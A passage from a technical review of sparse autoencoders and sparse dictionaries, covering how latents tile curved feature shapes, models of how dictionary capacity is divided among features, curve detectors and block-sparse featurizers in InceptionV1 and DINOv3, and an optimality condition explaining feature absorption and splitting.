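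The formula gives the best possible exact code, and an SAE can match it with four latents but not with eight. With four, the activations are the positive parts of $\cos\varphi$, $\sin\varphi$ and their negatives, which a ReLU encoder computes exactly. With eight, the ideal activation has a sharp peak at the latent's own angle, where a ReLU latent's activation is smooth.

The sparsity penalty can also be lowered without finer tiling. Olshausen and colleagues describe each pair of functions in their film-clip dictionaries by an amplitude, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a phase, which gives its position between the two functions. They penalize only the amplitude. On the circle, a single pair would then have a penalty of exactly 1 at every angle, a value that ordinary latents only approach as $N$ grows. Finer tiling therefore helps because the usual penalty applies to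 encoding the position on the circle as well as the presence of the feature.

### Dividing latents among features

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so a latent used to tile a circle more finely cannot represent something else. Michaud and colleagues studied this tradeoff with a model that Ari Brill had proposed for how neural networks divide their capacity.

In their version, an activation is a sum of a few features from a long list, and feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of the data. Let $n_i$ be the number of latents that serve feature $i$, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature, including the sparsity penalty. If each latent serves one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space, the losses add up. Training then amounts to choosing the $n_i$ that minimise

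$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Neither assumption is quite true. Absorption gives one latent parts of two features, and under superposition the features can't all be perpendicular. The researchers accept both for simplicity.

Suppose first that every feature is either present or absent. One latent lowers a feature's loss from 1 to the penalty weight, and a second latent doesn't lower it any further. The best dictionary of $N$ latents therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger dictionary only adds rarer features.

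Continuous features can use more than one latent. The model assumes two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large $\alpha$ means that features quickly become rare as we go down the list. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a feature falls slowly as we add latents, so even its thousandth latent still reduces the loss.

At the optimum, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes. On feature $i$ it saves an amount proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting these savings equal gives

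$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1. The terms $i^{-\gamma}$ then have a finite sum, so each common feature keeps a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes. The rarest feature with a latent is the one for which $N i^{-\gamma}$ is about 1, so the number of features found grows only as

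$$N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the exponent is 0.8. Ten times as many latents find about 6.3 times as many features, and a thousand times as many find about 250 times as many. The most common feature takes more than a fifth of the latents at every dictionary size.

A single continuous feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most common feature followed the slow power law and all others needed one latent each, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the most common feature. The same equations give this result for a $\beta$ between about 0.05 and 0.1.

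A circle takes up far fewer latents, because its loss above the floor falls as $1/N^2$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2. If a circle were the most common feature in that simulation, with an L1 weight of 0.1, it would take only about 9,000 of the 100 million latents before additional latents reduced the loss more on rarer features. So the model predicts trouble only for shapes where the benefit of each extra latent shrinks much more slowly.

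Loss falls more slowly for shapes with more dimensions. The surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions has $d - 1$ dimensions, so the spacing between $n$ latents covering it shrinks as $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, and the excess loss shrinks roughly as the square of the spacing. The excess loss therefore falls roughly as $1/n^2$ for a circle, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ for a sphere in seven dimensions. In SAEs trained on hollow spheres with many dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents.

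That figure probably exaggerates the danger, because it is the slope of the total loss, which includes a sparsity cost that no tiling can remove. The allocation depends only on the part of the loss that extra latents can still reduce, and that part falls faster in relative terms. A slope near the geometric estimate of a third would still be below the $\alpha$ of 0.5 in the simulation, but the dictionary would find more features than the measured slope suggests.

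### Features that vary in strength

All the points on a hollow sphere are the same distance from the centre, but a feature in a real network can also vary in strength, so its values would fill a thick shell or a ring with some width. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points at distances of 0.5 to 2 from the centre, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents for a shape in $d$ dimensions. The SAEs seemed to learn one positive and one negative latent for each dimension, and they did not use additional latents. This happened with both a ReLU encoder and a JumpReLU encoder, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

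The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument that tiling does not use up the latents in real dictionaries, because earlier work had found that language models show such variation in strength. They do not explain why tiling stops, but the form of the encoder may explain it.

A latent needs a threshold to be active on only a short arc, but the arc's width then depends on the input's distance from the center. Suppose a latent is active when its overlap with the input exceeds 0.71. It covers 45° to either side at distance 1 and 69° at distance 2, and it is never active at distance 0.5. Without a threshold, it would cover 90° to either side at every distance. The solution with four latents on a ring needs no thresholds, so it works equally well for weak and strong inputs.

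If this is the reason, the early stop is caused by the encoder and not by sparse coding in general. The L1 of the best exact code is proportional to a point's distance from the centre, so it is 21% lower with 24 latents than with four, whatever that distance is. A method that solves for the coefficients of each input separately, as image models do, could still achieve this reduction.

### Which regime are real dictionaries in?

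Michaud and colleagues say they can't settle whether real SAEs lose rare features this way, because they don't know how often the true features occur or what shapes they have. They made some rough estimates.

To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each was active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They infer from this an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But the frequencies in their model fall with exponent $1 + \alpha$, so these slopes would mean $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43. Any positive $\beta$ is larger than either value, which would put these dictionaries in the harmless regime.

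Both readings are uncertain because a latent's frequency can differ from that of the feature it represents. If a hundred latents tile one common feature, they appear in the sorted list as a hundred rarer items, which flattens the slope. A second estimate, which the researchers call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

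The researchers also looked for latents that cover one shape very finely, which should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs, nearest neighbours were more similar than random directions would be, but few were almost identical. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. The researchers inspected these latents in one SAE with 262,000 latents and found that every such neighbour was dead on a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents they inspected responded to single digits or letters. In an SAE for Inception-v1, an image model, a larger share of latents had near-identical neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

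This check detects only very fine tiling. On a circle, neighbouring latents reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are about 26 of them. On higher-dimensional shapes, which could use up the most latents, even thousands would leave wider gaps between neighbours.

### How common a concept must be to get its own latent

Templeton and colleagues tested directly which concepts a dictionary of a given size includes. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet short texts about chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each text, Claude described the five most active latents, and a human judged whether any description specifically named the concept.

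Concepts that were common in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually had none. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was roughly the same in all four categories, and always slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the largest of the three dictionaries had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

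The reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, though a user searching for a single New York City latent would find none.

The rule also constrains the two exponents of the allocation model, if word counts are a fair proxy for feature frequencies. The rarest feature with a latent has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, and to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when $\beta$ is smaller. The observed threshold fell roughly as $N^{-1}$, so the smaller exponent must be close to zero. If both were 0.5, the threshold would have fallen about 40-fold across these dictionaries, instead of about 12-fold. But the rule doesn't determine which exponent is small. If it is $\alpha$, almost all new latents go to new features,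 and if it is $\beta$, most may go to common features.

Individual examples show that larger dictionaries both refine existing latents and add new ones. The 1-million dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. Near these latents, the two larger dictionaries also had a group for earthquakes that the smallest lacked. The stitching experiments on GPT-2 found the same mixture in much smaller dictionaries.

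### Later evidence

In the closest later test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activations have entries. They examined how the SAEs represented quantities such as years, temperatures and colours, which form curved shapes in the model's activations.

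The researchers distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a shape. It captures the shape if a small fixed group of latents, about as many as the shape has dimensions, is active on every point and can reconstruct them all. It tiles the shape if different latents are active on different parts. Capture corresponds to the solution Michaud's team saw on shapes of varying strength.

In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of tiling and redundancy, which they call dilution, rather than capture. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what remained. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the shape's number of dimensions. Individual latents responded to limited, often overlapping stretches of the shape. In most SAEs, some latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten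 years, while others responded to the decade.

This weakens the argument from varying strength, since real SAEs did not learn the small solution it predicts. But it doesn't show that the SAEs are in the harmful regime, because the study did not estimate $\alpha$ or $\beta$ or test whether latents on common shapes displaced rarer features.

It also suggests that the allocation model leaves out a factor, since the number of latents that a shape takes up may depend on the sparsity setting as well as the size of the dictionary. In a synthetic test, the team mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, or about ten per shape. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, they split the shapes among unrelated latents, and with more, many redundant latents were active on each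 point.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (2026) is more favourable to large dictionaries. It reports that SAEs of increasing size, trained on two embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector), recovered a growing set of stable features. Some of the extra latents therefore find features that persist at larger sizes. But this result fits both regimes, because the number of features also keeps rising in the harmful one, only more slowly than the number of latents.

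## What happens when a network's activations encode orientation?

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Dictionaries learned from images also represent orientation, using edges that cover the range of angles, so they can be compared with dictionaries learned from the network's activations. Researchers first described these curves with single neurons, then with SAE latents, and in 2026 with one group of directions, called a block.

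### Ten neurons around a circle

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation. In the neuron they examined most closely, the response weakens as a curve turns away from the preferred orientation, and is around zero at about 45 degrees. As one neuron's response weakens, the next neuron's grows, so the ten together cover all orientations. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference to them, and they respond to curves of very different radii.

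To check that the neurons detect curves, the team drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. The best curves raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from curves, while many weaker ones came from images he had labelled as unrelated. When the team looked at what had activated the neuron in those images, they often found a faint curve that he had missed.

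The ten neurons cover the circle unevenly, leaving two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team attributes this partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps.

InceptionV1 was trained only to classify images, a task that doesn't directly reward neurons for detecting curves. Its neurons still tile the range of orientations before anyone fits a dictionary to them.

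### Latents in the gaps

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network. The SAEs had twice as many latents as neurons for the first layer, four times as many for the next two, and eight times as many for the last two, including mixed3b. In mixed3b, Gorton trained only on the neurons with 5×5 filters, which include most of the curve detectors.

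Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no neuron covered. The network had evidently represented these orientations as combinations of neurons, so people who looked at one neuron at a time had missed them.

Gorton also found that one of the double curve neurons decomposed mainly into three latents, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the third latent fell and those of the other two rose.

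Sparsity had the opposite effect in the example of coloured shapes, where it favoured merged latents. But a merged latent reduces the number of active latents only when its parts occur together. Two curves that face different ways probably seldom occur in the same small region of an image, so merging them would rarely reduce that number.

Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a systematic count. Gorton varied the penalty but not the number of latents, so the results don't show whether a larger dictionary would divide the circle more finely. In a later experiment, Gorton trained an SAE on all the neurons of mixed3b. Curve latents were among the most concentrated on the 5×5 neurons, but even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The first SAEs therefore had access to only part of some features.

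### How a block works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that neurons and latents both divide up something that the network represents as a whole. Most of the team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and Cammarata is one of the co-authors. They propose the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which resembles an SAE except that its basic unit is a group of $b$ directions instead of a single one. With $G$ such blocks, the model of an activation is

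$$x = \sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g D_g + r$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coefficients that determines how much of each direction to add. In its simplest form, a BSF works as follows:

1. The encoder computes $b$ coefficients for every block, which can be positive or negative.
2. For each block, it calculates the norm $\|z_g\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.
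3. It keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the coefficients of all other blocks to zero.
4. The decoder adds up the directions of the remaining blocks, using all $b$ coefficients of each.

Suppose two blocks of two directions have the coefficients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0), and only one block can be active ($k = 1$). Their norms are 1 and 0.9, so the first block stays active and keeps both its coefficients. An ordinary code limited to two active elements would keep 0.9 and 0.8, one from each block.

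On the circle from the tiling calculation, the norm of a single block with two directions is 1 at every angle, like the amplitude of a film-clip pair, and only the balance between the block's two coefficients changes with the angle.

The BSF selects blocks by the norm of their coefficients because the choice of directions inside a block is arbitrary. Rotating the directions within the space they span, and rotating the coefficients to match, changes neither the block's contribution to $x$ nor the norm. A single coefficient therefore has no fixed meaning. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues use the norm to measure how strongly the concept is present. They then find the directions in which the block's contributions vary most, and use the position along them to describe which version of the concept is present. They leave out the ReLU because it would confine the contributions of a two-direction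 block to a quarter of its plane.

They justify the selection rule with a probability model. Each block is active with probability $\pi$, and the coefficients of an active block are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. If the residual is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

$$\frac{1}{2} \Big\| x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\Big( \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, \mathrm{vol}(B_R) \Big)$$

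where $\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball. The penalty depends on how many blocks are active but not on where in the ball the coefficients lie, so moving around inside a block costs nothing. It is higher for rarer blocks and, unless $R$ is small, for blocks with more directions. A large block therefore has to remove more error to be worth activating.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for a large dictionary, so the team tried three approximations:

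- The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps $k$ blocks, but the directions in each block must be perpendicular and of length 1. The encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned scale factor.
- The group lasso BSF has no fixed number of active blocks. It multiplies each block's coefficients by $1 - \theta/\|z_g\|$, or by zero if that is negative, and penalizes the sum of the norms. With a threshold $\theta$ of 2, a block with norm 5 shrinks to 3 and a block with norm 1.5 is switched off.

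### One block for every curve

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 directions per block on InceptionV1 and measured how its blocks responded to drawn curves. One block was active at every orientation and contained the whole circle of orientations, while individual neurons and latents had each covered only a slice of it.

The circle is more complicated than the two-dimensional one in the tiling calculation. As a curve turns through the angle $\theta$, the block's contribution changes, and the team split this change into waves:

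$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big( u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta \big)$$

Here $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are fixed vectors, and the formula leaves out the constant part. The wave with $\omega = 1$ repeats after a full turn and accounted for 59% of the variance. The wave with $\omega = 2$ repeats after half a turn, so it has the same value for curves facing opposite directions. It accounted for 18%. The wave with $\omega = 3$ repeats every 120 degrees and accounted for 12%.

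A decomposition into waves can find some power at any frequency, even in noise, so the team checked whether the higher waves were real. They passed an artificial input with only the first wave through the same block, and the output also had only the first wave. When they added noise, the second and third waves each accounted for about 0.04% of the power. The network's own activations had more power in the higher waves than the block's output did, with 26% in the second and 17% in the third. So the higher waves come from the network, not the BSF.

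But these waves don't necessarily mean that the network represents orientation in several separate ways. As with steerable filters, a response to a narrower range of angles contains more frequencies, so ten neurons that each respond only within about 45 degrees of their preferred orientation would produce higher-frequency waves anyway. The check with noise doesn't distinguish this effect from a separate code for half-turns. Fel and colleagues suggest that some neurons that respond equally to opposite curves use the second wave, but their analysis of InceptionV1 is purely statistical, so it doesn't test what later layers use.

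The same uncertainty applies to their claim that the many curve latents are an artifact of the SAE and not a property of the network. This is plausible for the latents, because the sparsity penalty alone is enough to produce tiling. But the neurons also tile the circle, and they are part of the network. The slices matter to the computation if later layers respond to particular neurons, but the circle may be the better description if those layers combine all the neurons. The block shows that the activations can be described as one connected shape.

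### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data made from 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were straight lines and half were curved shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points on four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and calculated how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed.

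The three BSFs recovered 93% to 97% of the variance on average, close to the 99% that was possible when the researchers supplied the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered about 53%, even though it could use as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions. The data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, which is what a BSF assumes, so the test shows that the training procedure works when that assumption is true.

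Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), of Columbia University, independently repeated this kind of test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They compared a Grassmannian BSF with 256 blocks of three directions to an SAE with the same number of parameters. They also tried two methods that group an SAE's latents after training, based on how the latents' activity is related. In the second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

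| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped after training | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Grassmannian BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF again scored highest, but its lead was smaller than in the original test and its score was well below 0.93. Fel and colleagues reported each method at the best configuration they found, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram used one that should have suited the data. Grouping latents after training closed much of the gap when the features were independent, so an ordinary SAE contains some of the information about shapes.

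Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that a feature can be split between blocks. In ten training runs that differed only in their random start, lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had one block each, but other shapes were sometimes divided between two. This happened in dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks, including the one with as many blocks as features. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature was split.

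Unlike in tiling, the two blocks in this kind of splitting contain nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape, instead of different stretches of it. Both seem to start learning the same feature early in training, then each specialises in the parts the other misses. The researchers don't fully understand why. They reduced the problem with a rule that prevents two overlapping blocks from being active on the same input. On the correlated data, this increased the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

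They also trained BSFs on two large image models, DINOv3 and CLIP. Switching off blocks affected the concepts those blocks seemed to represent, but most concepts were split among several blocks, so the researchers had to switch off quite a few at once. They did not repeat the InceptionV1 experiment, so their study does not test the curve result.

### Are blocks a shorter description?

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared codes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coefficients, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

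Blocks save most on the first part, identifying what is active. If a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions and 16 blocks are active, identifying them takes about $\log_2 \binom{8192}{16} \approx 164$ bits. An ordinary SAE with the same 24,576 directions and 48 active ones needs about 497 bits, because any 48 directions could be active together. The saving is smaller if the SAE needs fewer active latents, as it often does with tiling.

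The team ran the comparison on DINOv3 and allowed an error of 20% of the variance because that much error hardly affected image classification or segmentation. Depth estimation tolerated only about 10%. The Grassmannian BSF described the activations in fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and its best block size was two to four directions. The best size for the vanilla BSF was one to three. A block of one is an SAE with signed coefficients, so in some settings larger blocks seem to have saved no bits.

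The differences between neighbouring block sizes were small, so Fel and colleagues are more confident that blocks help than that any particular size is best. The best block size also tended to fall as the number of blocks rose, presumably because a large dictionary can cover a shape with several small blocks.

They also measured how many of its directions a block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, divides the total variance by the variance in the strongest direction, so it is 1 if a block uses a single direction. It levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 directions, and the team concludes that concepts in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional on average. They also used the effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions and showed vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 directions using about ten of them. The typical dimension of a concept therefore depends on how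 much weak variation we count as part of it.

One DINOv3 block seemed to follow the lighting of a scene. The researchers rendered twelve objects with the sun at different positions, and the block's norm followed the brightness for all of them. They say that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they don't show an SAE's response to the same images. Brightness varies only in strength, so a single latent's activation could in principle follow it too, which makes this weaker evidence for blocks than the curves are.

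### Image models took the same step earlier

A dictionary for image patches needs separate elements for the same edge at different positions. Researchers had several ways to avoid these copies long before BSFs. A convolutional dictionary applies each pattern at every position, so the algorithm needs to learn it only once. The wavelet model with three to six learned patterns also applied each pattern at multiple scales.

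InceptionV1 is also convolutional, so it applies the same neurons at every position in the image. Each of Gorton's data points was an activation vector from a single position, so her latents didn't have to cover different positions. The ridges in the 10× image dictionary cover both angle and position. The number of edge elements in that dictionary therefore can't be compared directly with the number of curve latents in Gorton's.

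Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, learned just one pattern. Their model's dictionary consists of 500 to 4,000 copies of this pattern, each moved, rotated and stretched by randomly chosen amounts. During training, the model adjusts the pattern to suit all the copies at once. On small colour photographs, the pattern became a Gabor-like edge.

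They compared this with ordinary sparse coding at the same four dictionary sizes, training both on 5,000 images. The model with one pattern often needed only about half as many coefficients to reach the same error on new images. But 5,000 images are very few for an ordinary dictionary, and many elements in the larger dictionaries were copies of training images. The result therefore shows that building in the transformations saves training data, but not that one pattern would still do better with plenty of data. The model could stretch the pattern to at most about 2.5 times its original proportions, so it had no equivalent of the long ridges or round blobs that large dictionaries learn.

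Sharing a pattern reduces the number of elements to learn, but the code is still tiled, because a dictionary made of 4,000 copies has 4,000 fixed choices for each image. If an edge falls between two copies, the code must either use both or represent the edge with some error.

The complex basis functions that Olshausen and colleagues trained on film clips avoid this, because position can vary continuously inside an element. Each element has two patterns, $\phi^R$ and $\phi^I$, and contributes

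$$\sigma\, (\cos\alpha\; \phi^R + \sin\alpha\; \phi^I)$$

to the image, where $\sigma$ is the pair's amplitude and $\alpha$ its phase. This is a block with two directions, whose norm is $\sigma$. If the two patterns are perpendicular and equally long, the group lasso BSF has the same kind of sparsity penalty, the sum of the amplitudes.

The film-clip model had 400 such pairs, each covering 20×20 pixels. The two patterns in each pair became the same small edge or set of stripes, with one shifted a quarter of a cycle from the other, although the researchers hadn't required this. Changing the phase therefore slides the stripes sideways. When something moved in a clip, the amplitude tended to persist while the phase advanced steadily. The separate coefficients of the two patterns rose and fell from frame to frame.

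Fel and colleagues also point to independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000. It learns groups of filters and combines each group's outputs into a single energy value. Much like the response of a complex cell in the visual cortex, this value indicates that an edge is present but not its exact position. A BSF keeps the position as well. Independent subspace analysis also requires the researcher to set the group size in advance.

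### What the number of elements counts

How many elements a dictionary needs depends on which variations each element already includes.

| Model | Variation inside one element | Variation that needs more elements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch dictionary | strength | position, angle, scale, shape |
| Convolutional dictionary | strength, position | angle, scale, shape |
| Complex basis functions | strength, small shifts | larger shifts, angle, scale, shape |
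| One pattern with transformations | strength, position, angle, scale | other shapes |
| Curve block in InceptionV1 | strength, orientation | other concepts |

For InceptionV1, we could say that one block replaces ten neurons and an even larger set of latents. This reduces the number of things a person has to find and the number of separate choices in the code, although the block has 16 directions, more than the number of neurons in the family. A count of elements is therefore informative only with a description of what each element can do.

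### What blocks leave open

With blocks, the user must choose how many directions each block has as well as how many blocks there are. If the three waves occupy perpendicular planes, a block with two directions could capture about 59% of the curve block's variation, and a block would need six directions to capture 89%. The average of three directions for DINOv3 would be too few for these curves, and a block of 16 would be larger than a plain line needs.

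A block that is too large can also merge concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of three directions that had absorbed up to three unrelated straight-line features. They tried to avoid this by mixing blocks of one, two and three directions. The mixture could have reached a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but none of their four training methods matched features to blocks of the right size. The usual rule selected large blocks too often, and correcting for size made it select small ones too often.

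Hierarchies pose a different problem from circles. Positions on a circle vary smoothly, whereas "short" is a specific case of "starts with S". If the block for "short" has two directions, it can represent both the word and its first letter. The S block can then stay inactive on that token, which reduces the number of active blocks from two to one.

Absorption may be even easier for a block than for a latent. A latent contains the two features in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent stays partly active when their strengths vary. A block with two directions can represent any ratio, so the parent's block has nothing to correct. This is a prediction from the objective, not a measurement, but it suggests that blocks could fix tiling and make absorption worse.

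Fel and colleagues expect blocks to be a poor fit for language or video if applied directly, just as SAEs are a poor fit for curved shapes. They also expect hierarchical or overlapping concepts to need other kinds of element.

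## Is the difference due to the method or to what is being coded?

As image dictionaries grow, their elements divide up angles and positions more finely and new shapes appear, while in larger SAEs, broad latents split and general ones stop firing on some inputs they should cover. The cause could be the method, since SAEs compute their coefficients differently, or the data, since text has categories within categories and photographs mostly vary continuously. But researchers in both fields train dictionaries to minimise squared error plus a sparsity penalty, so whatever follows from that objective alone must apply to both. Dorrell (2026) derived several such consequences in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. These results suggest that the shared objective drives the changes in both fields, while the data, the signs of the coefficients and the readers' expectations affect what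 those changes look like.

Dorrell studied the version with an L1 penalty, elements of length 1, an offset vector $b$, and nonnegative coefficients. The theory leaves out the SAE encoder and assumes that every input gets the best possible coefficients for the dictionary, the ones an iterative method would find.

### Why "labrador" and "dog" cannot both survive

In an optimal dictionary, no small change to the elements and coefficients lowers the objective. Dorrell proves that in such a dictionary, no element is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. Consider an element for "dog" that is active on every mention of a dog, and one for "labrador" that is active only on mentions of labradors. Both can stay only if

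$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \frac{\max\,\{a_{\text{lab}} : a_{\text{dog}} = 0\}}{\mathrm{mean}(a_{\text{lab}})}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, and $a_{\text{lab}}$ and $a_{\text{dog}}$ are the coefficients. The mean is over all tokens, and the maximum is over the tokens on which the dog element is inactive. Every labrador is a dog, so the maximum is zero. The left side is positive for any two different directions, so the condition fails. This form of the condition applies to a single pair when both elements are inactive on some tokens. The full condition constrains each element against all the others at once.

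We can see why by adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the dog direction to the labrador direction and, on each labrador token, lowering the dog coefficient by $\varepsilon$ times the labrador coefficient. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For each unit of labrador activity, the lower dog coefficient reduces the L1 penalty by $\varepsilon$. But the labrador direction is now longer, and rescaling it to length 1 raises its coefficient, which adds back about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$. The net saving is about $\varepsilon(1 - \cos\theta)$, which gives the left side of the condition.

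If the labrador element were also active on some tokens without the dog element, this change would push the dog coefficient below zero on those tokens. We could avoid that by raising the dog coefficient on every token and using $b$ to cancel the rise, but this would increase the L1 penalty on every token. The right side of the condition measures that increase.

The calculation for "short" and the letter S was one instance of this argument. Shi and colleagues objected that the calculation covers only one family of codes. Dorrell's proof partly answers this objection, because it rules out a strict parent and child whatever else the dictionary contains, but it doesn't determine which dictionary takes their place.

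Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making the categories exclusive. Splitting replaces the dog element with a separate element for each breed, such as labradors or poodles. Absorption keeps the dog element, but it now means only "a dog of some breed that has no element". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category. Exclusive categories with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition if some tokens belong to none of them. If at least half of all tokens belong to none, exclusive categories satisfy it whatever their directions.

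The condition still allows the dog and labrador elements to be active together sometimes, though. If their directions are perpendicular, the labrador element only has to reach its average activity once while the dog element is silent, so partial absorption is possible.

Dorrell also derives a condition on what a dictionary may leave in the residual. When a dictionary has a dog element but no labrador element, the dog element has to take up part of the labrador direction, even if the network stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions. Chanin and colleagues measured this mixing as feature hedging, although Dorrell doesn't use the name. Hedging in small dictionaries and absorption in large ones follow from the same objective.

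### Do trained SAEs obey the condition?

Dorrell tested an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On about 65,000 tokens of web text from the same source as its training data, 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, also with no violations. Dorrell also tested each of the 25 latents that came closest to failing against up to 100 others jointly, and found no violations.

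This test is easy to pass. A latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens, always at the same strength, has an average activity of 1/200 of that strength. The left side of the condition is at most 2, so a single activation without the supposed parent, at a hundredth of the usual strength, is enough to pass. The result therefore shows that the SAE has no strict hierarchies among its common latents, but it gives little information about pairs in which the child is almost always active with the parent.

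To check that a real SAE could fail, Dorrell ran the same latents on other text. English Wikipedia and two other broad text collections produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responds to foreign words inside English text, such as "résumé". It is active so widely on French Wikipedia that it includes every token where a latent for words like "as" is active. On code, a latent for stray spaces in prose is active throughout the indentation, and a latent that responds to islands and beaches on web text is active only inside that indentation.

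These pairs are not hierarchies in the training text, where the island latent and the stray-space latent were never active together, and the foreign-word latent was almost always silent when the grammatical latents were active. The violations arise because the same latents respond differently to unfamiliar text, which suggests that an SAE trained on French or code would arrange its latents differently.

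Dorrell repeated the test on web text but fed the SAE activations from other layers. There were 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10. Most of the layer 6 pairs shared one parent, a latent that is active on up to 38% of a passage's early tokens at layer 8 but on all of them at layer 6.

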